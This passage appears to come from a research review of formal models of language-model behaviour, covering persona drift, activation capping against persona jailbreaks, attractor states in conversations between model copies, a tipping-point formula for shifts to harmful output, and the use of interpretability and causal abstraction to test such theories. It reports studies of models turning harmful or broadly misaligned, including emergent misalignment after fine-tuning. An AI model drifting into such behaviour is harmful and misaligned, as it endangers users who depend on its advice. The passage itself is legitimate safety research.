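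An experiment would be more convincing than a regression. After ten turns of emotional conversation, a simulated user could switch to ordinary coding questions. If m is 0, the model should return to its usual position at once, and if m is 0.7, it should be about halfway back after two coding questions. The result matters to developers because starting a fresh conversation removes whatever has persisted from earlier turns but doesn't prevent the next distressing message from having an effect.

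Even if m is 0, the conversation can drift further and further from the Assistant, because users respond to what the model writes. Suppose a message that is one unit more unusual moves the reply c units away from the Assistant, and each unit of that distance makes the user's next message k units more unusual. Each round then multiplies a disturbance by c × k. If c is 0.9, the disturbance shrinks to 72% of its size each round when k is 0.8, and grows by 8% when k is 1.2. An analysis that takes the recorded messages as given can't detect this loop.

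Lu and colleagues also tested a way to keep models in their usual persona, called activation capping. It changes the activation h to

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is a vector of length 1 along the axis, h·v is the position along it and τ is a minimum. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the correction adds 2. If the position is 7, nothing changes. Capping reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a character by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering their scores on tests of ability. But it acts within each reply, so it could work equally well whether m is large or zero.

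### Conversations between copies of a model

The word "attractor" became common in discussions of language models after Anthropic published its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the new model's abilities and risks. The system card described a "spiritual bliss" attractor in conversations between copies of the model, as Ko and Geiping (2026) recount in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. More than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with a very small vocabulary.

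Ko and Geiping looked for less dramatic patterns in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, held between two copies of one model or between two different models. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so the result reflected how a model discussed a subject more than the subject itself. Debates between copies started in a shared region and moved toward a different region for each model. Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like basins".

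They measured how distinct the regions are with a separation score:

score = average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints / spread of the model's own endpoints.

An endpoint is the last reply of a debate, and the spread is the average squared distance of a model's endpoints from their center. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping interpret values above 1 as separation, but the score can't be below 1, because the average squared distance between two sets of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centers. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. Lower scores don't prove that the regions overlap, because the neighbor's endpoints may be less spread out, but scores in this range are poor evidence of separation.

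Repeated runs are better evidence. Selected debates ended in similar regions when Ko and Geiping repeated them with three random seeds. The models also moved toward separate regions when neither copy had a side to defend, so the pattern doesn't come only from the debate roles.

For debates between different models, Ko and Geiping calculated how far each model moved toward its partner. A pull of 0 means a model ended level with its own usual endpoint, and a pull of 1 means it ended level with its partner's. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull (0.27) and GPT-4.1 nano the highest (0.67), so Ko and Geiping describe Claude as a resistant attractor and GPT-4.1 nano as malleable. The models also moved sideways, by 0.73 to 0.89 of the distance between the two usual endpoints.

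Chance alone could produce numbers of this size. Three unrelated random points in a space with hundreds of dimensions form a roughly equilateral triangle. If the three endpoints were unrelated in this way, the pull would be about 0.5 and the sideways movement about 0.87. A model could also appear resistant because its endpoints vary little from run to run. To find out how much of the pull is influence, we could repeat the calculation with a second debate between copies in place of the mixed debate.

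Other results are more likely to reflect influence. On average, different models ended 23.6% closer together than their usual endpoints, although two speakers in one debate may also sound alike because they are answering the same points. Models paired with Claude Haiku commented more on the conversation itself, which was already Haiku's most distinctive habit.

### When is an attractor more than a label?

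Ko and Geiping say they use "attractor" by analogy. Their debates show that a model ends up in a similar region when it starts from different topics and random seeds. To fit the definition of an attractor, the model must also return to that region after a small disturbance. A model with a habitual style could reach the same region every time, yet never return to it after a disturbance.

In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) studied sudden change, mainly with GPT-4o mini. In each run, a program fed the model's output back to it for 30 steps and inserted other text partway through. Kaplanski grouped the outputs into clusters of similar text, then checked whether the insertion had moved the run out of its cluster and whether the run was still outside at the end.

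Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters 35% of the time. If researchers compare final clusters without accounting for this rate, they will mistake much of the model's ordinary randomness for an effect of the disturbance.

In one version, the program kept only the latest 12,000 characters, and about 36% of runs ended outside their original cluster after 400 tokens (about 300 words) were inserted. When the program kept the whole history, about 50% ended outside it after a 400-token insertion and 75 to 80% after a 1,500-token one. Runs with the shorter memory were therefore more likely to return, but the program had usually deleted the inserted text by the end, so the return came at least partly from that deletion rather than from a restoring force in the model. An attractor found this way is a property of the model and its memory rule together.

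The content of the disturbance mattered as well as its length. With full history and large insertions, 54 to 58% of runs stayed outside their original cluster when the inserted text was repetitive, and 74 to 79% did when it was varied. A claim that a model has an attractor should therefore specify the kind and size of disturbance the model recovers from, how quickly it recovers, and how much of the conversation remains in its context.

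Researchers could test whether the "spiritual bliss" conversations have an attractor by inserting a message, such as a request to plan a budget. The term would be justified if the two copies of Claude returned to gratitude and symbols while the request was still in their context.

### A tipping point inside one attention head

The equations so far describe a model's behavior without deriving it from the model's internal workings. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, try to derive sudden changes from attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of a text. They start with a single attention head, the basic unit of this mechanism.

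Each token is a vector. The dot product of two vectors is larger when they are long and point in similar directions. In the simplest version, an attention head takes the dot product of the last token with every token so far and converts the results into weights that sum to 1. It then averages the token vectors with these weights to get a context vector, c. The next token is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with c.

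Let A be the prompt, B a desirable continuation and D an undesirable one. After the head has produced n copies of B, the context vector is proportional to

e^(A·B) × A + n × e^(B·B) × B.

The output tips to D when c·D exceeds c·B. Solving for n gives the number of B's before the first D:

n* = [(A·B − A·D) × e^(A·B)] / [(B·D − B·B) × e^(B·B)],

rounded up to a whole number. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the prompt favors B over D. The bottom measures how strongly each new B favors D over B. With several tokens in the prompt, the top becomes a sum over them.

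*Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) gives an example with A = (0.383, −0.321), B = (0.820, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.500), omitting a third coordinate that is zero for all of them. The dot products are 0.314 for A·B, 0.171 for A·D, 0.672 for B·B and 0.710 for B·D. The formula gives about 2.65, so the output is three B's followed by D. The output then stays at D because D's dot product with itself is larger than with B.

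The prompt keeps the output at B until its share of the attention becomes too small. In this example, the tipping point is 21%, and the prompt's share falls to 41% after one B, 26% after two and 19% after three, so the output tips after the third. Putting A in the prompt twice doubles the calculated number of B's needed to 5.3, so the output tips after the sixth. Adding polite words has almost no effect if their vectors are unrelated to both B and D.

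The formula is exact for this head, so a simulation of the head will always agree with it. But delayed tipping requires B·D to be larger than B·B, which is impossible if all the vectors have the same length, because a vector's dot product is then largest with itself. The example meets this condition because D is longer than B. Real transformers usually rescale the vectors before attention and multiply them by learned matrices, so only measurements can show whether a trained network meets it.

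### Eighteen combinations of model and prompt

To apply the formula to whole networks, Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, treat all the layers as one effective head and each kind of content as one vector:

n* = Σᵢ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) × e^(Pᵢ·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) × e^(B·B/T)].

Here P₁, P₂ and so on are the vectors of the content so far, and Σᵢ means summing over them. T is a constant set by how the network scales its attention. B is the average activation in the next-to-last layer for six desirable phrases, such as statements that the Earth is round, and D is the same average for six undesirable ones.

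The experiments ran GPT-2 and five other models with 124 to 410 million parameters on three prompts each, plus a control. The models always generated the most probable next token, which removes randomness. A language model labelled each generated sentence as desirable or not, and human labels matched all of its labels.

In 16 of the 18 combinations, the vectors and the sentence labels agreed on whether undesirable content appeared. In the other two, the models wrote sentences such as "The Earth is not flat", which the vectors grouped with undesirable content. The formula also correctly classified tipping as immediate or delayed in 15 of 16 cases, after Johnson and Huo excluded two that were too close to the boundary.

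The reported p-value of 0.0007 for predicting 16 of 18 cases correctly is based on a comparison with coin flips. Always predicting immediate tipping would have been right in 13 of the 18. A method with that success rate would get at least 16 right about 9% of the time, even if the cases were independent. The results are therefore only modestly better than this baseline.

They also provide little evidence about n*, because tipping was immediate in most cases. An immediate tip requires only that the prompt is already closer to D than to B. To test the part of the formula that involves accumulating attention, we would need to take many cases with different predicted delays, such as 5, 20 and 80 sentences, and check whether the observed delays match.

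"Undesirable" is also broad here, covering incorrect, harmful, off-topic and degenerate text. Small models that always choose the most probable token often repeat themselves. A formula for when GPT-2 starts repeating a phrase may be correct without explaining why an assistant gives dangerous advice.

### The extension to many layers

In July 2026, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, replaced the single effective head with a chain of layers. Each layer keeps its input and adds a mixture of the tokens so far. The state at the latest token is then a blend of A and B, and it reaches the boundary with D when

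the prompt's share = B·(D − B) / [(A − B)·(B − D)].

With the example vectors, this is the same 21% as before. In the calculations, adding layers makes the prompt's share fall more slowly and delays tipping, although the extra delay can level off after the first few layers.

The derivation uses one attention head per layer and ignores word order, the learned matrices and the rescaling of vectors. It also leaves out the network's other main component, the multilayer perceptron, which transforms each token separately. Huo and Johnson removed the rescaling and the perceptrons from GPT-2 and found that attention alone could still produce a sudden switch to repeated text. In the full network, however, other components may cause or prevent such a switch.

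With no fitted parameters, the extended theory correctly classified tipping as immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases. Six of the seven models were the ones from February, so only three cases came from a new model, Pythia-12B. Those three are the most interesting because Pythia-12B, with 12 billion parameters, is about 30 times the size of the largest earlier model. A larger set of new models would be a much stronger test.

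*Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (Bhattacharjee and Lee, 2025) provides some independent support for the theory's picture of attention. The study used the learned matrices of every attention head in GPT-2 to predict which token should dominate in a given context. Suppressing the heads that best matched the predictions changed the output probabilities as expected. This supports the theory's account of individual next-token choices, but it doesn't test when a long response will turn harmful.

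### From GPT-2 to a deployed assistant

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, extend the claim to the most advanced models. They predict a shift from the sign of

x = C·(D − B),

where C is the state of the conversation. A positive x means that C is more aligned with undesirable content than with desirable content. That may be a useful warning signal, but it becomes a forecast only if an equation also predicts how C will change.

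The evidence from a deployed assistant is indirect. Johnson and Huo cite a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which ChatGPT-4o gave harmful answers in 53% of 1,200 responses to risky prompts. The rate was 44% for self-harm and 66% for eating disorders. They say this variation fits the formula because different subjects have different vectors. But almost any theory would predict some variation between subjects, and nobody outside OpenAI can calculate n* for ChatGPT-4o because its activations aren't public.

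Further training could also remove the effect. Johnson and Huo accept that RLHF can change the vectors so much that B·D never exceeds B·B for a given subject, which would make desirable content a permanent attractor. They reply that a new subject or a hostile prompt could raise B·D above B·B again. If so, the important question for an assistant is how often B·D exceeds B·B after training, and the tests on small pretrained models can't measure this.

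Randomness is a smaller difficulty. Deployed assistants usually choose randomly among several probable tokens, and Johnson and Huo expect this to blur the tipping point without removing it. An experimenter could check this by generating many responses to each prompt and comparing the average delay with n*.

Conversations pose a larger problem. For a single response, the formula implies that the tipping point is fixed from the start, because it depends only on the prompt and the trained vectors. In a conversation, each new user message adds a term to the sum and changes n*. The sum also doesn't depend on the order of its terms. But in Johnson and Huo's own conversations, GPT-2 answered the same question differently depending on the order of the earlier questions, and Lu and colleagues found that the latest message predicts the persona well. A version for assistants would at least have to weight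 recent messages differently from old ones.

The open models in *The Assistant Axis* would suit a direct test, because anyone can measure their activations and they already have assistant training. An experimenter could define B and D from replies in the usual persona and replies far from it, calculate n* at the start of each conversation, and predict the turn at which the model will leave that persona. The formula would have to predict this turn better than a simple regression on the latest user message.

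## What can a theory add when the network is already fully specified?

The tipping formula treats all the layers of a network as one attention head. One could object that this simplification is unnecessary, since anyone with the weights can run every layer, and a similar objection applies to every formal model of a language model. Psychologists write formal theories partly because nobody can specify the brain exactly. A language model's code and weights are already an exact computational model of its behavior, with nothing left to fit. An experimenter can run them on a prompt to get the true probability of every possible next token, or change an activation and run them again to see the effect. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate a language model's training and internal operations in ways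 that are impossible with a brain.

In Guest and Martin's terms, a language model's specification and implementation exist before the theorist starts work. A simpler model, with persona weights or a discount for repeated evidence, can at best match the network's behavior and will usually do worse. If so, researchers who want to know why a model misbehaves should focus on mechanistic interpretability, which explains behavior through the computations inside the network.

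The objection is right about any single prompt, because we can run the network and see what it does. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A developer who wants to know which of them will draw harmful answers can't run them all, and so needs a generalization. Interpretability researchers want generalizations too, so the disagreement is about where to look for them.

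### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

A complete description of a system doesn't necessarily explain it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) accept that someone could write a language model as one enormous mathematical function, but argue that the function alone would not explain the model's behavior in any particular situation.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether complete data and unlimited experiments are enough to understand a system. They applied standard neuroscience methods to an exact simulation of the 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. They treated starting up each of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a behavior of the chip.

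Engineers already know what a good explanation of this chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, performs an operation such as adding two numbers, and stores the result. This explanation refers to parts such as registers and adders, each made of many transistors, and mostly ignores the individual transistors.

The neuroscience methods didn't lead to that account. Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others were necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations that the game happens to need, but a careless researcher might conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of a few transistors also closely tracked the brightness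 of the last pixel drawn, although none of the five they examined had a direct role in setting it.

Other results were partly correct. A method that summarizes the activity of all the transistors with a few signals detected the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing. Another method correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds intermediate results, but missed an influence in the opposite direction.

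The "Donkey Kong transistor" is a useful warning for research on personas. The persona subspace that Nadaf removed during fine-tuning was necessary for broad misalignment, just as the transistor was necessary for the game to run. In both cases, finding that the part is necessary doesn't establish what it does.

However, the study is stronger evidence against collecting data without a hypothesis than against mechanistic interpretability. Jonas and Kording say that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could guess it, and that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also warn against generalizing from processors to brains. The same caution applies to language models, because nobody designed a trained network around personas the way engineers designed the chip around registers and adders. The network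 may therefore have no equally tidy description.

### How short can a useful description be?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, think that understanding a network requires a compact description of it, and they doubt that one exists for networks that do complicated things. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, although 255,168 games are possible. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and a program that plays it well needs an enormous number of weights. The code that trains such a program is short, however, so Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how networks learn instead of what the finished weights do.

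Lillicrap and Kording's argument seriously challenges persona theories, which describe a finished network with a few variables. Supporters might point to physics, where temperature and pressure describe a gas without tracking every atom. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique. They conclude that a compact description can't perform the brain's tasks in any domain where the world is too complicated to summarize.

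A persona theory only has to predict a few facts about the network's answers, such as how often they are misaligned, not reproduce its computation. A Go program's rating is a theory of this kind. Under the Elo rating system, a program rated 200 points above its opponent should score about 76% against it. The rating is useless for choosing a move, but it predicts results without any information about the weights. Lillicrap and Kording themselves accept that a compact but inexact model could be useful for prediction, and give eye movements as an example.

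Whether a few variables are enough remains in doubt and seems to depend on the behavior. The belief dynamics formula fits hundreds of measurements with four numbers, but a single misalignment rate was a poor guide to which behaviors had changed in the models Domingues and colleagues tested.

Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, propose a way to weigh a theory's length against its accuracy. They call a simple model that predicts some aspect of a larger model's output a metamodel. It might predict only whether the output will get stuck repeating a phrase. They would choose the rule with the lowest

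score = length of the rule + α × remaining uncertainty about the output,

with length and uncertainty both in bits. The factor α sets how much accuracy matters, and it should be larger when we want to predict many outputs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of a model's answers are misaligned and we only want to predict which ones. Without a rule, the uncertainty is about 0.72 bits per answer. A rule that divides the questions into two equal groups, open-ended questions with 38% misaligned answers and narrow ones with 2%, lowers the average uncertainty to 0.55 bits. If α is the number of answers and the rule takes 100 bits to write down, it saves more bits than it uses after about 580 answers.

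A copy of the network is also a rule. With 7 billion weights at 16 bits each, it is 112 billion bits long. Even if it removed all the uncertainty, it would save only 0.72 bits per answer, so the savings would match its length only after about 155 billion answers. Holtzman and colleagues call this a degenerate case, because a copy predicts everything without bringing us closer to an explanation.

A defender of the objection can reply that the weights are already on a disk, so using them takes no extra effort. This is a good reply if someone only wants predictions about this one network, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what to expect from the next network.

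### Levels of analysis

A theory may apply to many networks if it describes something they have in common, such as the task they were trained on. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which we can study any system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to language models. The right-hand column below applies it to the persona theories.

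| Level | Question | A claim about personas at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what would an ideal solution be? | To predict text well, a network should infer who is writing |
| Algorithmic | Which representations and steps approximate that solution? | Examples and steering add to the log odds of a persona |
| Implementation | Which physical parts carry out those steps? | Particular layers and attention heads write along the persona directions |

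Ku and colleagues describe a prediction that McCoy and colleagues made at the computational level. A network trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where its frequency shouldn't matter. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. It also decoded messages in a simple cipher 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable series of words.

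The prediction didn't require GPT-4's weights, which aren't public. Someone with the weights could have measured the same accuracies, but would have had no particular reason to compare 29 with 30. However, the prediction gives only the direction of the difference and doesn't specify a gap of 80 points.

A theory at this level can also be useful where it fails. Ku and colleagues suggest using departures from ideal Bayesian inference to find behavior that needs an explanation at another level. For example, the belief dynamics formula discounts later examples, and this departure may have an algorithmic cause, such as how attention is divided among a growing number of examples.

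According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), we still fail to predict many of a language model's behaviors from its objective, data and architecture, even though we seem to understand the model at all three levels: the hardware, the matrix multiplications that turn input into output, and the objective that training minimizes. One reason is that networks with the same architecture all follow the same recipe for matrix multiplications, whether or not they praise Nazis, so knowing the recipe still leaves us without the algorithm that a particular network learned.

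The levels may not separate cleanly. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the boundary between algorithm and implementation, and that some researchers doubt whether every behavior can be explained by its function. A persona theory could therefore be right about what an ideal predictor would do but wrong about a network that predicts text by other means.

### New models and future training runs

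Holtzman and colleagues ask what researchers would do if a company released the "Newformer", an imaginary model that outperforms every transformer but has a different design, without attention. Tools that analyze attention would be useless, but researchers could still ask whether the model copies from its prompt, or how many examples it needs to learn a task. Similarly, when transformers replaced recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, methods for visualizing the internal gates of those networks no longer applied.

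Behavioral theories don't necessarily hold after such a change either. They can be tested on any model that produces text, but Schreiber and Goldstein didn't find emergent misalignment consistently even among transformers.

The objection that a fully specified network needs no theory is weakest before training, when the final weights don't exist yet. Training is also a fully specified program, so a developer choosing between datasets could run it, but testing every pair among 20 candidates would take 190 runs, and more if she repeated them with different random seeds. A theory that predicted even the approximate result from the data and the original model would save most of this work.

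Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of training is emerging, which they call "learning mechanics". They agree that nothing about training is hidden and see complexity as the main obstacle. Their theory would predict overall statistics, such as how a network's performance improves with more data and computing power. It wouldn't necessarily explain why training on insecure code makes one model hostile and leaves another unchanged, since two networks can perform equally well overall and behave very differently toward users. Progress in learning mechanics could help justify an assumption in a persona theory, for instance that small weight changes have linear effects, but it can't replace the persona theory.

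### What does an internal state represent?

Interpretability researchers may find a direction in a network's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that this isn't enough to conclude that the network has beliefs, because the finding can't distinguish believing a statement from merely accepting it. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across situations, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake.

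The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label such as "true" from the activations, but it could succeed equally well in both cases. To tell the cases apart, we have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes and observe how the system behaves.

Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by generating an electric field, and they adjust it when another fish's field interferes. Researchers first studied this response with electrical signals that covered the whole fish. By watching fish hunt, they learned that these signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce local ones. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

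The same ambiguity affects persona directions. A direction that separates reckless from cautious speakers could represent the network's estimate of the Assistant's character, or only the manner of the text it is producing. An experimenter could ask the model for the same medical advice twice, once for a novel and once for a real patient, then compare the activations and the answers. If the direction is equally active in both cases but only the advice for the novel is harmful, the direction probably represents something like the role the model is playing.

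Friedman and Duede say that interpretability is still worth pursuing but is not even the largest part of the explanation. Their examples don't establish the second claim, because they mostly concern probes and similar attempts to match internal states to beliefs, desires and intentions. Researchers can also combine internal interventions with varied behavioral tests, as Bigelow and colleagues did with steering and prompts of different lengths. Behavior can be ambiguous too. Millière and Buckner note that GPT-3 passed standard tests of whether it could track other people's false beliefs, but did much worse after small changes to the questions. It may have memorized patterns from similar tests in its training data, so its success alone couldn't show how it got the answers.

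### Do the parts of the theory exist in the network?

Some philosophers of science require more than accurate predictions from a mechanistic explanation. The parts of the model and the relationships between them must also correspond to real parts and causal relationships. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, discuss this requirement for the reverse case, in which a language model serves as a model of human language. They distinguish how-actually explanations, which identify the mechanism that actually produces a phenomenon, from how-possibly explanations, which describe a way it could happen.

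One example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two kinds of agents live on a grid, and each agent moves if fewer than, say, a third of its neighbors are of its own kind. The grid becomes segregated. Schelling showed that segregation doesn't require strong prejudice, though not that real cities became segregated this way. Similarly, the linear toy model of fine-tuning shows that bad behavior can spread without any inference about an author. To claim that it spreads this way in GPT-4o, someone would have to find the shared feature in GPT-4o.

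Causal abstraction makes this demand precise. A high-level model is a causal abstraction of a network if we always get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate the result into the high-level model's variables, or translate first and then make the corresponding intervention on the high-level model. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) takes this definition from work by Geiger and colleagues.

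*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Our hypothesis might be that the network first computes x + y, stores it somewhere and then adds z. To test this, we run the network on two inputs, for example a base input of 1, 2 and 3 and a source input of 4, 6 and 9. We copy the activations at the suspected location from the source run into the base run and let the network finish. This is an interchange intervention. If the location stores x + y, the output should be 10 + 3, or 13. Other outputs would suggest other hypotheses:

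| Output after the exchange | What the copied activations carry |
|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing that affects the output |
| 9, 10 or 12 | x, y or z alone |
| 13 | x + y |
| 15 | x + z |
| 16 | y + z |
| 19 | All three numbers |

A single output of 13 could be luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network and the high-level model give the same output.

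This is a stricter test than using a probe. For example, a network could have only two hidden neurons, a = x + y + z and b = x + y, and output a. A probe can read x + y perfectly from b. But when we copy b from the source run, the output stays at 6, because nothing downstream uses b.

This network can pass the test if we choose different coordinates. Suppose we describe the hidden layer by b and the difference a − b, which is 3 in the base run. If we replace b with 10 and keep the difference at 3, both a and the output become 13. We have changed only how we divide the network's activations into variables. Distributed alignment search, a common method described in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), considers only perpendicular directions, so this network would fail its test.

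With enough freedom in choosing coordinates, the test becomes meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, some nonlinear translation maps any network perfectly onto any algorithm. They also found such translations in practice, including ones that matched untrained language models with random weights to an algorithm with 100% accuracy on a task that requires working out which of two named people receives something.

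Allowing only linear translations avoids this general result, but a linear test would miss any information the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be, though they report that the translation needed for perfect accuracy becomes simpler as training progresses. A sensible control is therefore to apply the same kind of translation to an untrained network and count only the difference in accuracy as evidence. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* points out a narrower weakness, which is that the accuracy score compares only the final outputs and ignores the high-level model's other variables.

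The belief dynamics formula could face such a test. In the earlier invented version, the log odds are −6 + 2m + √N for steering strength m and N examples. A base run with m = 1 and 16 examples gives the persona's answer a probability of 50%, and a source run with no steering and 64 examples gives it 88%. If the copied activations carry the total log odds, the base run should now give 88%. If they carry only the evidence from the examples, the base run's steering still adds to the log odds, and the result should be 98%. A result of 50% would mean that the copied activations do not affect the answer. *Task Vector Geometry* came close to this test by replacing mixture coefficients in small transformers, but a pretrained language model with real personas would be much harder to test.

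### Four tests of added value

Running the network already produces its outputs, so a theory needs some other advantage. It might use far fewer numbers, apply to new models, correctly predict the effects of interventions, or make predictions before training. The table applies these tests to the belief dynamics formula (a model of persona inference) and the probit line (a data model of how bad behavior spreads between domains).

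| Test | Belief dynamics formula | Probit line |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer numbers | Four, for 725 averages from each combination of persona and model | Two for each ordered pair of domains |
| New models | Needs a new fit for every model and persona | Typical error of about 10 percentage points for a model left out of the fit |
| Interventions | Predicts the joint effect of examples and moderate steering, but not of extreme steering | Holds when the learning rate changes, but for unsafe behavior the slope depends on which layers are trained |
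| Before training | No rule for how fine-tuning changes the four numbers | Needs the trained model's rate in the training domain |

Both are short, and each does well on one of the next two tests. The formula predicts interventions better, as we would expect if it describes something closer to a mechanism. The line transfers better, although it has no variables that could correspond to parts of a network.

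Neither the formula nor the line makes predictions before training, when a theory would be most valuable. Once the network is trained, running a few hundred more prompts takes little compute and gives a more accurate result than either.

The full specification could help here, because the original weights are available before fine-tuning. In the toy model, the fraction of a trained change that carries over to another domain is a ratio of two kernels, and anyone with the weights can calculate both for a real network. If the thresholds for bad behavior are about equally spread out in the two domains, this fraction should also equal the slope of the probit line. Mukherjee and colleagues have already measured slopes for many pairs of domains, so a researcher could calculate the fractions from the original models and check whether they match those slopes.
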